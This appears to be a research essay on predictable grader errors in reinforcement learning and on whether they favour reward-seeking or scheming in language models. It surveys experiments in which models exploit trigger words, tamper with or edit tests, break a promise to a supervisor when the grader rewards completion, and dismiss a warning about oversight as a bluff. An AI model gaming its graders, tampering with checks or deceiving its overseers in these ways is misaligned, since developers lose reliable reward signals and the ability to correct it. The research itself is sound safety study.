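If a rater gives different verdicts at random when shown the same answer twice, no model can predict that part of the rater's behaviour, however capable it is. It is therefore useful to know how large this random part is. Repeat ratings don't show its size directly, because a model can predict a rater's verdict better than the rater's own second verdict does.

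Let $q$ be the probability that the rater accepts a given answer on any one reading, and suppose readings are independent. Two readings then agree with probability $A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The best predictor always predicts the more likely verdict and is right with probability $m = \max(q, 1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.8, two readings agree 68% of the time, but the best predictor is right 80% of the time. A second reading is a worse predictor because it contains random error of its own. So a model could predict people's choices better than their own earlier choices do.

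For a large set of answers with different values of $q$, the averages satisfy

$$A \le m \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If a rater's repeat verdicts agree 85% of the time, the highest possible accuracy in predicting those verdicts is between 85% and about 92%. It is 85% if the rater is certain about most answers and chooses at random on the rest, and about 92% if the rater is equally uncertain about every answer.

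The bounds are valid only if the readings are independent and the policy sees nothing that explains why they differ. Raters who remember their first verdict will repeat it, which makes them look more predictable than they are. Conversely, if a rater is harsher in the evening and the policy can see the time, it can predict some of the apparent randomness.

A rater's consistency is also no sign of accuracy. A rater who always mistakes a confident tone for a correct answer will agree with all their earlier verdicts. Regrading reveals only the errors that change between readings, and a policy could most reliably learn the errors that stay the same. Developers can still use regrading in an audit, as long as they don't take agreement as proof that the errors are harmless.

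A policy can exploit a rater's errors even if it can't reliably predict single verdicts. Suppose that a rater accepts right answers 60% of the time and elaborate wrong ones 70% of the time, with each verdict otherwise random. Nobody can predict the verdict on an elaborate wrong answer with more than 70% accuracy, so the grading would look very noisy to most people. But elaborate wrong answers get an average reward of 0.7 and right ones 0.6, and that difference is enough for training to favour the wrong answers.

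### Predicting a label and knowing that it is wrong

Most of the studies above measure whether a model can predict a label, which it can do without detecting that the label is wrong. A network trained on the workers' labels from Wei and colleagues could learn to answer "man" for pictures like the one of the man holding a flatfish. It would accurately predict the workers' error, but the labels would not distinguish these pictures from those of a man with nothing in his hands, where "man" is the right label.

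Noisy labels by themselves can't make the distinction. In the method of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, the rater first forms a true preference between two answers and then sometimes records the opposite. If the true preference favours the first answer with probability $p$, and the rater flips the choice with probability $\varepsilon$, the first answer wins with probability

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1 - p)$$

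Now suppose the first answer wins 70% of the time. People might be divided 70 to 30, with no records wrong ($p = 0.7$, $\varepsilon = 0$). Everyone might prefer the first answer, with 30% of the records wrong ($p = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$). Or everyone might prefer the second, with 70% of the records wrong ($p = 0$, $\varepsilon = 0.7$). All three cases produce the same data, so we could not distinguish them by collecting more data of the same kind.

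Xu and colleagues get around this by adding assumptions. They let the flip probability depend on only a few features, such as the lengths of the answers. They also train the language model for a while before adjusting the flip estimates, because networks tend to learn general patterns first and individual mistakes later. This should work for scattered mistakes, but a bias that runs through the whole dataset is itself a general pattern, so the model would probably learn it as a genuine preference in that first stage. For example, if raters nearly always favoured the longer answer, the method might treat the rare choices of a shorter one as errors.

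Information about the raters can help predict which labels are wrong. In *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) built a model that uses features of each rater to predict and correct wrong labels, and they report that it improved on existing methods. Their raters were neural networks of varying quality, described by features such as size and training time. For human raters, the equivalents would be experience, expertise and past biases. Developers often have records of these that a policy usually lacks.

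What a capable policy often does have is its own opinion about the right answer. If it can solve a mathematics problem, it doesn't need the grader's labels to find out what is true, and it can compare its solution with the verdict it expects. The two abilities can come separately:

| | Can predict the verdict | Can't predict the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the right answer** | Can tell in advance that the grader will be wrong | Answers correctly and sometimes loses reward for it |
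| **Doesn't know the right answer** | Can give the grader what it accepts, without knowing whether it's true | Gives its best guess |

More capable models should move towards the top row on tasks with checkable answers. The confidence experiment of Burns and colleagues is some evidence for this, since the student could correctly answer many questions that had been mislabelled. It is less clear what would put a model in the top row on questions of taste or judgement, where the only evidence about the right answer may be what people say.

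A policy can gain reward from errors without being in the top row. Training rewards it for matching the verdict, so a policy that has learned which answers graders accept will be rewarded even if it classifies those answers as correct.

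## Does reinforcement learning find and use such patterns?

Reinforcement learning finds some patterns in a grader's errors and misses others. In experiments, some models learned to exploit a flaw within a few dozen updates, while others finished training without exploiting a flaw that a developer could describe in one sentence. Whether a policy learns to exploit an error depends in large part on whether it ever produces the behaviour that triggers the error, and on how reliably the grader rewards that behaviour.

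### Errors planted in an arithmetic grader

The arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues show this most clearly, because a program could compute the true reward for every answer. Each problem involved adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. The main runs used two base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Each of the 500 training updates used 64 new problems, with four answers per problem. The trained models then answered 500 new problems.

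| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
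| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of the problems right and OLMo got 16.2%. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's final accuracy by only 3.4 points. A grader that accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly" lowered it by 21 points, and when the word was "python" instead, Qwen got almost no problems right.

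Egashira and colleagues distinguish three kinds of damage. In a *delay*, true accuracy lags behind that of a cleanly trained model but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then levels off too low. In a *collapse*, it falls. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo finished 13.5 points short when the grader rejected half of its right answers. The first trigger word caused a plateau and the second caused a collapse. Both results recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

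The grader that accepted approximate answers is an example of how learning can plateau. By about the fiftieth update, the models' wrong answers had moved close enough to the right ones that the grader accepted nearly all of them. Nearly every answer was then rewarded, so almost all the advantages were zero and learning stalled.

A plateau also leaves more of the model's ability intact. With 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% at least once, nearly as many as the cleanly trained model (91.0%). The one trained on "python" solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before any training.

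### Why one trigger word did more harm than another

Training strengthened the whole style of answer in which the rewarded word usually occurred, not just the word itself. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then solved the problem in the ordinary way. When it was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. On the problem from the first section, whose answer is 79.637, one such answer was −33.054.

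Egashira and colleagues measure how well that style fits the task with the *conditional advantage*. Let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect grader, and let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain trigger $t$. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, so the four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger occurs in both right answers and one wrong one, $C(t)$ is 1/3. A positive value means answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same problems.

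To test whether this predicts the damage, Egashira and colleagues chose about 60 short phrases, each of which occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. They then trained a separate model for each phrase, with a grader that accepted every answer containing it. Four of the runs illustrate the results:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
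| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau even if they were uncommon at first, because they became more common as the model learned to solve the problems. The effect of phrases with a negative conditional advantage depended on how common they were at first. The common phrase "reason step by" came from the instructions in the prompt, and the model eventually repeated those instructions instead of answering. The less common "let me verify" disappeared, and the model learned almost as if the grader were perfect.

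"Let me verify" disappeared even though any answer containing it earned full reward and training never directly discouraged it. The size of the groups may explain this. At a frequency of 5.9%, about 78% of groups of four contain no answer with the phrase. For "reason step by", the share is 58%. Rewards in groups without the trigger phrase depend only on correctness, so they strengthen ways of solving the problem that don't use it. The phrase's advantage also shrinks as the model improves, because a correct answer without it earns the same reward.

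Even the least common of these triggers occurred in one answer in twenty, so the runs are good evidence about flaws that a model encounters often but weak evidence about flaws it would almost never encounter by chance.

### Patterns that the models did not use

The length-based errors described earlier followed a regular pattern, but the rewarded lengths were hard to hit unless the interval was wide or close to the answers' usual length of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). A model can insert a word at any point, but it has to control the whole answer to reach a given length.

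As described earlier, the "python" trigger went unused for a different reason when it worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues also tested a version that worked 80% of the time. Qwen's accuracy at first seemed to be collapsing, but it began to recover after about 100 updates and ended somewhat below the clean level. This fits the earlier comparison of expected rewards, since a wrong answer with the trigger earns an average of 0.8, which is still less than a model can earn by mastering the task.

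Gupta and Joshi suggest that the models ignored the half-working trigger because its conditional advantage was too low. That can't be the whole explanation, because conditional advantage is calculated from a perfect grader's rewards, so at the start of training it is the same whether the trigger works always or half the time. The lower reward from a trigger that works only half the time must also have mattered.

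An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training. Its grader had the same flaw that ruined the base models, but it learned as if the grader were perfect. Other grader flaws did harm it. When the trigger was "Certainly", its performance levelled off below the base model's. Graders that accepted approximate answers made it collapse unless the tolerance was as small as one part in 10,000.

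One grader flaw can also keep a policy from exploiting another. When the grader both rejected English answers and accepted answers containing "Certainly", Qwen again switched to Chinese and stopped using the English trigger. It suffered only a delay, while OLMo collapsed completely under the same grader.

A policy can learn to exploit a pattern in the reward errors only if it can reach the trigger for those errors and doing so earns reward reliably enough to compete with solving the task.

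### Biases planted in a judging model

Similar conditions seem to govern how long a policy takes to find a flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of open-ended task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. One judging model scored each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge looked for a single irrelevant feature, and any answer that had it received a bonus:

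$$\text{reward} = \text{score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the point at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers passed set thresholds.

They compared these dates with an odds ratio from the first 60 updates, before any exploitation. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. Like conditional advantage, it measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers.

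| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at update | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | Never | Not given |
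| Health | Three-part format | Never | Not given |

Features that good answers already tended to have were exploited sooner. This relationship is only suggestive because there were just six such runs. The date for the format bias could be from 301 to 443, depending on the thresholds.

Two of the eight biases were never exploited, although the bonus was available from the start. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks and that longer training might have uncovered them. The self-praise results support the point about longer training, since both cases appeared only after 400 updates.

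Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing. The model produced it 66% of the time when explicitly asked to, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. The format's share among top-scoring answers took about 140 updates to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, so a larger bonus did not make up for this difficulty.

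When the models did find a bias, it could undo the benefit of training. Unbiased training raised the model's score on the health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Weak unit tests are a natural source of false positives. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three coding models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks. Half the runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other half used a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang preregistered the main questions and the criteria for answering them before the data existed.

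The errors were predictable before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs on each task that were later found to be false positives. On tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Roughly half of all these apparent false positives were wrong programs, and the rest had other causes, such as mistakes in the stricter tests.

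Yet exploitation did not grow during training. In the first quarter, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 15.2% in the last. The weak tests added 8.4 points to the model's training reward but did little measurable harm to its ability. On new tasks, it scored 0.2 points lower than the model trained on stricter tests, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

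Zhang offers an explanation based on later, exploratory analysis. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a right one, so when a group contains both, training does not favour the wrong one. Training reinforces only wrong code when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program. Even then, the model had no single trick to learn. On the task that produced false positives most persistently, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to seek them out.

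Zhang ran two of the three models for 800 updates to check whether 400 had been too few. Neither showed growth in the share of groups whose accepted programs were all wrong. This evidence is fairly strong for deepseek-coder-1.3b, where the experiment could probably have detected a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 updates. It is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, where the experiment would have missed a total rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

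### Rewarding a model's own mistakes

When answer keys are taken from a model's own mistakes, like those of Zhu and Kang described earlier, the model can already make the rewarded errors when training starts. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned 149% more reward on average with these keys than with correct ones, and its output became less varied. The loss of accuracy across several mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

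Training on wrong keys also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The trained model did slightly better than the untrained one with one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points worse with several.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses with real human errors and much larger models. They took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. These results show that natural errors can harm large models, but not whether the models learned to imitate the annotators' mistakes or just received less useful feedback.

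### Would a more capable policy find more?

In most of these experiments, a model had to produce a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it. The main runs of Egashira and colleagues each produced 128,000 answers. A trigger that occurs in one answer in twenty would appear about 6,400 times in such a run, even if it never became more common. One that occurs once in a million answers would have a 12% chance of appearing.

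When triggers are rare, whether a policy finds them depends heavily on luck. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) in which ten training runs differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed after the policy found that the judge accepted worthless answers, most of them empty.

A policy that reasons about its grader might not need luck to find a shortcut. If it could infer from the task that the grader was unlikely to check some part of the answer, it could deliberately try a shortcut on that part. A one-in-a-million behaviour might then appear in the first few episodes, and training could reinforce it.

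Some experiments suggest that knowledge and reasoning help models find and use such patterns. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues let models tamper with the tests that graded them. Two of eight models learned to do so without special preparation. When six models were first trained on examples of which 1.2% contained tampering, two began tampering within 100 updates and did so in up to 80% to 90% of their attempts. A little prior exposure can thus help some models find a trigger, although most of the prepared models still tampered little or not at all.

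Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles whose checker tested only the final labels. Some models trained by reinforcement learning listed the labels instead of finding the underlying rule. Gupta and Joshi report that such shortcuts became more common with greater reasoning effort and longer training. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning helps a policy find flaws, but it doesn't show that the models reasoned about the checker. They may have switched to listing labels because the rule was hard to find.

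Capable models also exploit graders in tests outside training. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models took shortcuts in 0% to 22.3% of cases in a benchmark of tool use graded by scripts. In the OpenAI and Apollo Research example described earlier, a model followed a grader's preference that the researchers had planted in its input. These results show that capable models can act on what they learn about a grader, but they don't show how often models would discover a natural flaw that their developers had missed.

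Greater ability also reduces the benefit of exploiting false positives. A policy that solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most five points of reward from them. The potential gain is greatest on tasks the policy can't solve. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found that models able to alter their own tests succeeded in doing so most readily when honest work earned little.

Zhang's study also includes an exploratory test of whether large models can recognise wrongly accepted code. It measures this by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrongly accepted one, so guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 0.9 when it read the small models' programs without running them. It scored only 0.62 on its own programs, and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 0.64 on its own. The small models' programs and the large models'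 own were different sets, so the scores are not directly comparable.

A policy might still be able to exploit the noise despite these low scores. Most of what the large models could detect in their own work came from differences between tasks, so they may have been recognising which tasks had weak tests. A policy that can do this could put less effort into tasks whose tests look weak, much as the earlier policy slacked in long episodes. Zhang did not train the large models on these rewards, so the study doesn't show whether they would do this.

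Nobody has run the experiments that would settle the question. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 46 studies that trained a policy, of which 44 used a Qwen model and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of agents that carry out long tasks with tools, where a policy may have the most opportunity to learn about its grader. The planted-trigger experiments described here used models of at most 32 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang's larger models faced natural errors, but nobody tested whether the models could predict these errors.

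To test this directly, researchers could plant a flaw that the untrained model almost never triggers but that a careful reader could infer from the task. They could then compare a policy that reasons at length before answering with one that doesn't, and record how soon each starts to use the flaw. None of these experiments made that comparison.

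## Which motivations gain if the noise is predictable?

Predictable errors benefit any motivation that leads a policy to exploit them. Policies that give the same answers get the same reward, whatever their reasons. Predictable errors can therefore favour one motivation over another only if the favoured one leads to answers with higher reward, is easier to act on, or is easier for training to find.

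### What a policy needs to profit from an error

To gain from a reward error, a policy must predict the error and be able to produce the behaviour it rewards. The policy must also be disposed to behave that way when doing so means departing from the task.

A policy with the intended motivation lacks this disposition, but that protects the developer only when the policy recognises that the reward departs from what the developer intended. Suppose raters overrate long, confident explanations. A policy that wants to help could conclude from its rewards that people find such explanations useful. It would then exploit the raters' error while trying to do the task as it understood it.

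The intended motivation can also coexist with *local habits*, which are learned responses to particular cues. For example, a policy might do most tasks properly but open every answer with a phrase that the grader overrates, because such answers scored well in training. The policy can do this without any concept of a grader, whereas a reward-seeker or a schemer needs one.

| Motivation | Familiar error pattern | New pattern that the policy could work out | Unpredictable errors |
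|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gives up the extra reward if it recognises the error | Same | No gain |
| Intended plus local habits | Collects the extra reward | No gain | No gain |
| Reward-seeking | Collects it, minus the cost of reasoning about the grader | Collects it when its guesses are right | Pays the cost for no gain |
| Scheming | Like reward-seeking, but may avoid conspicuous exploits | Same | Pays the cost for no gain |

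A reward-seeker can lose more reward by reasoning about the grader than it gains from exploiting it. In the earlier example, polishing only the long answers earned 0.036 more than honest work, so a reward-seeker that lost more than 0.036 by studying the grader would have earned less than an honest policy.

Some policies can also learn more about the grader as they go. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly by learning how the scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, August 2026).

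Models may also keep track of which graders are weak without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the paper on the OpenAI and Apollo Research study described earlier, cites Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between training environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. We would expect this if the model benefited from thinking about its grader, but such thinking may also have helped it understand what the task required.

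### Why many different errors might favour reward-seeking

A policy would need separate habits to exploit weak unit tests, lenient mathematics checkers and easily fooled judging models, but it could exploit all of them by working out what the grader will accept. Redwood Research's essay *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as a reason to expect reward-seeking and similar motivations. Training may favour a goal that applies in every context because it reinforces that goal in more situations.

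An invented example shows how much the number of error patterns matters. Suppose one episode in ten contains a flaw in the grader, and exploiting the flaw raises expected reward by 0.5. A habit exploits one kind of flaw perfectly. A reward-seeker spots 60% of all flaws but loses 0.01 per episode to effort and wrong guesses, so its net gain is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.02 per episode.

A simple rule from evolutionary theory describes how fast a disposition spreads. If $p$ is how often the policy acts on it and $\Delta$ is its average gain in reward per episode, then

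$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta$$

with time measured in units that absorb the learning rate. Suppose the policy starts out showing each habit in 1 of every 100 episodes where it would pay, and reward-seeking in only 1 of every 10,000 episodes. The table compares a grader with 100 rare flaws and a grader with two common ones.

| | 100 flaws | 2 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with each flaw | 0.1% | 5% |
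| Average gain from one habit | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| Average gain from reward-seeking | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Time for a habit to reach 50% | 9,190 | 184 |
| Time for reward-seeking to reach 50% | 461 | 461 |

With 100 flaws, reward-seeking spreads about 20 times as fast as any one habit, although it starts out much rarer. With two flaws, the habits spread first. Once the policy has both of them, reward-seeking brings no further gain and still costs 0.01 per episode, so training would select against it. Both graders have flaws in the same share of episodes, and the only difference is how many kinds of flaw there are. (Random noise on top would reduce the gains from both kinds of disposition.)

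The full set of 100 habits would eventually earn 0.05 per episode, more than reward-seeking earns, but only if the policy trained on the same 100 flaws long enough to learn them all. If developers keep adding tasks with new flaws, the habits may never earn as much as reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that presents a toy mathematical model of how reward-seeking could emerge, works through a fuller version of this race. On each type of task, the policy either reasons about reward or doesn't, so its expected reward is

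$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the probability that it reasons about reward, $s$ is its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ is its average reward when it doesn't. Training tends to raise $p$ as long as $s$ is greater than $\ell$. But the policy also gets better at the task itself, which raises $\ell$ and can close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

The outcome then depends on what carries over between tasks. In the main case, a policy that learns to reason about reward on one type of task does so more often on others, whereas skill at one task hardly helps with the next. Adding task types therefore makes reward-seeking spread faster but doesn't speed up the growth of local skill. Above a certain number of task types, reward-seeking wins. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more task types it needs to win, and the relationship is roughly a straight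 line on a log-log plot.

The result held in simulations where tasks differed, with more transfer between similar tasks. The numbers of task types mean little, because the simulations adjusted the distances between tasks to keep the threshold within a convenient range. The model also leaves out penalties for long reasoning and assumes that thinking about reward is beneficial on average.

Predictable errors are one reason that assumption might be true. If the grader's errors are unpredictable and right answers still get more reward than wrong ones, studying the errors can't make $s$ greater than $\ell$. But reasoning about the grader can increase a policy's reward even if the grader makes no errors. For example, a vague programming task may not say how to handle an empty file, and a policy that reasons about what the tests probably check may write better code. So reward-seeking could spread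 without any noise, and removing predictable errors would remove only one of its advantages.

### The case for local habits

Training can teach a policy to exploit an error without the policy thinking about reward. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the models that learned to open with "Certainly" only had to produce the word by chance and be rewarded for it. A reflex like this takes almost no time or text, while a policy that works out the grader's preferences afresh in each episode needs both and may reach the wrong conclusion. Højmark and colleagues note that current models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards.

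Reward-seeking may also be less general than it is in the toy models. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary conversation but reason explicitly about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

A policy's response to new information can help distinguish habit from flexible pursuit of reward. A policy that pursues approval should drop a flattering phrase if it learns that the phrase annoys the person judging it, whereas a policy with a habit would keep using it. Some observers argue that most misbehaviour in everyday use looks like habit by this standard, since models keep using stock phrases even after agreeing with a user's objection to them. On difficult tasks that are clearly graded, however, the same models can behave much more flexibly, learning from a failed way of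 cheating and trying another. On this view, a model may have both dispositions and switch between them depending on whether the task looks like a test.

Other observers reply that models also cheat in ordinary programming work, especially on long, unsupervised jobs. They add that more varied training could make models' habits so sensitive to context that the distinction loses its meaning. Both sides rely mostly on personal experience with different kinds of work, so they may disagree partly because they give the models different tasks.

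Even a phrase that persists after complaints isn't conclusive evidence of a habit. A reward-seeker might keep using the phrase if it expected a separate judge to score the conversation later and thought the judge liked the phrase. To interpret the behaviour, we would need to know whose approval the model believed it was seeking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues test this by changing the model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap in the grader's favour is 70 percentage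 points. The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users share the grader's preference.

Two models that had learned to cheat provide the most relevant results for choosing between habits and a general disposition. Redwood Research trained the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks graded by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues then compared them with the original models on short Python tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

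If the models had learned only a habit of editing test files, this training shouldn't have made them more responsive to a grader's preferences about loops, because the invented documents never mentioned test files. The results therefore suggest that training on one kind of exploit can strengthen a more general disposition, which we would not expect from the two-flaw example above.

But Højmark and colleagues used only the original models as a baseline for the models that cheated, not copies trained on the same tasks with tests they couldn't edit. Programming practice under any grader might make a model more attentive to graders, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the increase came from the flaw. Editing a test file is also a more blatant exploit than giving an answer that a careless grader will accept.

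Højmark and colleagues found similar evidence in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during capabilities-focused training and before any safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set those three against one another. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer programming exercises.

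Another version of the test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
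|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This is fairly strong evidence that the model became more reward-seeking during training, at least on tasks like these. We can infer little from it about the role of predictable errors, because Højmark and colleagues did not measure how often o3's graders erred or whether the model could foresee the errors. The evidence also comes from a single training run. According to *Physics of RL*, a wide variety of tasks would be enough to produce such a trend as long as thinking about reward helped the model get more of it, whether or not the graders were noisy.

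### Why the errors don't separate reward-seekers from schemers

A reward-seeker and a schemer can both study the grader, predict the same errors and give the same answers. They then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either motivation. The method of Højmark and colleagues also can't distinguish them, because both change their behaviour when they learn that the grader rewards something different.

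*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a report on capabilities training at OpenAI, shows how hard it is to distinguish them in a real model. In its test, which resembles the earlier one with odd and even numbers, a hint about the reward contradicts the instruction. A late version of o3 followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model. It followed hints in fields labelled "score" or "grade" but not in ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not just obeying any stray instruction. It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read.

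Warnings reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The model sometimes followed the hint even after being told that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, or that developers would almost certainly check its answer. When told in another variant that a human would read its reasoning if it disobeyed, the model often concluded that this was a bluff.

Some readers took this as a sign that the model cared only about reward in the current episode. One commenter argued that a schemer would avoid such an obvious exploit, because developers would notice it and could train it away. Redwood Research describes a deliberate test based on the same reasoning. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept and give itself the maximum reward, while a schemer should decline because it could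 lose its chance of release by accepting.

A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning disagreed, saying that "we can't tell what it is". Developers rarely retrain a model heavily because of a small exploit, so a schemer might correctly conclude that it had little to lose. The model had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to hide its behaviour. A schemer could also have learned to go for reward out of habit, without thinking about its long-term goal each time. The researcher still doubted that this model was pursuing a long-term plan, but because it wasn't capable enough rather than because of how it behaved in the test.

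These objections make obvious cheating weaker evidence of harmless short-sightedness, but they don't make scheming the more likely explanation. When a policy leaves a flaw alone, that is no better evidence of its motivation, because it may have the intended motivation, may not have noticed the flaw, or may be avoiding attention.

Other differences between the two motivations could still affect which one training produces. According to Redwood Research, a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning that links reward to its later goal. If that step never changes the policy's behavior in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. A schemer that avoids conspicuous exploits also gets less reward than a reward-seeker that uses them.

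Starting conditions could also affect which motivation gains, just as they might affect whether training with a perfect grader favors the intended motivation or reward-seeking. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate how the solution that training reaches can depend on which strategies the policy tries first.

The developers' response to cheating could have the opposite effect. If they retrain or discard models that visibly exploit errors, a policy gains by exploiting only errors the developers won't notice, or by giving up some reward to avoid suspicion. Redwood Research warns that this could select for schemers, or for *influence-seekers*, which want to keep shaping the model's behaviour after release, even if they must give up reward now. Predictable errors could then favour reward-seekers while nobody is checking for exploits,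 and more cautious motivations once developers start removing the models they catch.

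## How can developers test whether noise is random, and can they make it so?

Developers may find a pattern in grading errors, but no test can show that the errors are random, because a test covers only the predictors and answers that the developers tried. Developers can remove some patterns by changing who grades each answer and when, but this doesn't remove errors that all their graders share.

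### Regrade the same answers

The simplest test is to have the grader score some answers twice and count how often the verdicts differ. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the two differ on 18% of answers. A fixed program such as a unit test normally gives the same verdict every time, so its errors are reproducible.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply this test to people who choose the better of two answers. In their model, a rater judges each item carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. A careful rater may also waver between readings, to a degree $\delta$. The rater's two labels then agree with probability

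$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the labels agree 86% of the time. A rater who is always careful but wavers more ($\eta = 1$, $\delta = 0.28$) produces the same agreement rate, so developers can't distinguish carelessness from indecision by agreement alone. The model also assumes that raters are equally careful on every item. To check this, developers would have to calculate agreement separately for long and short answers, or for each topic.

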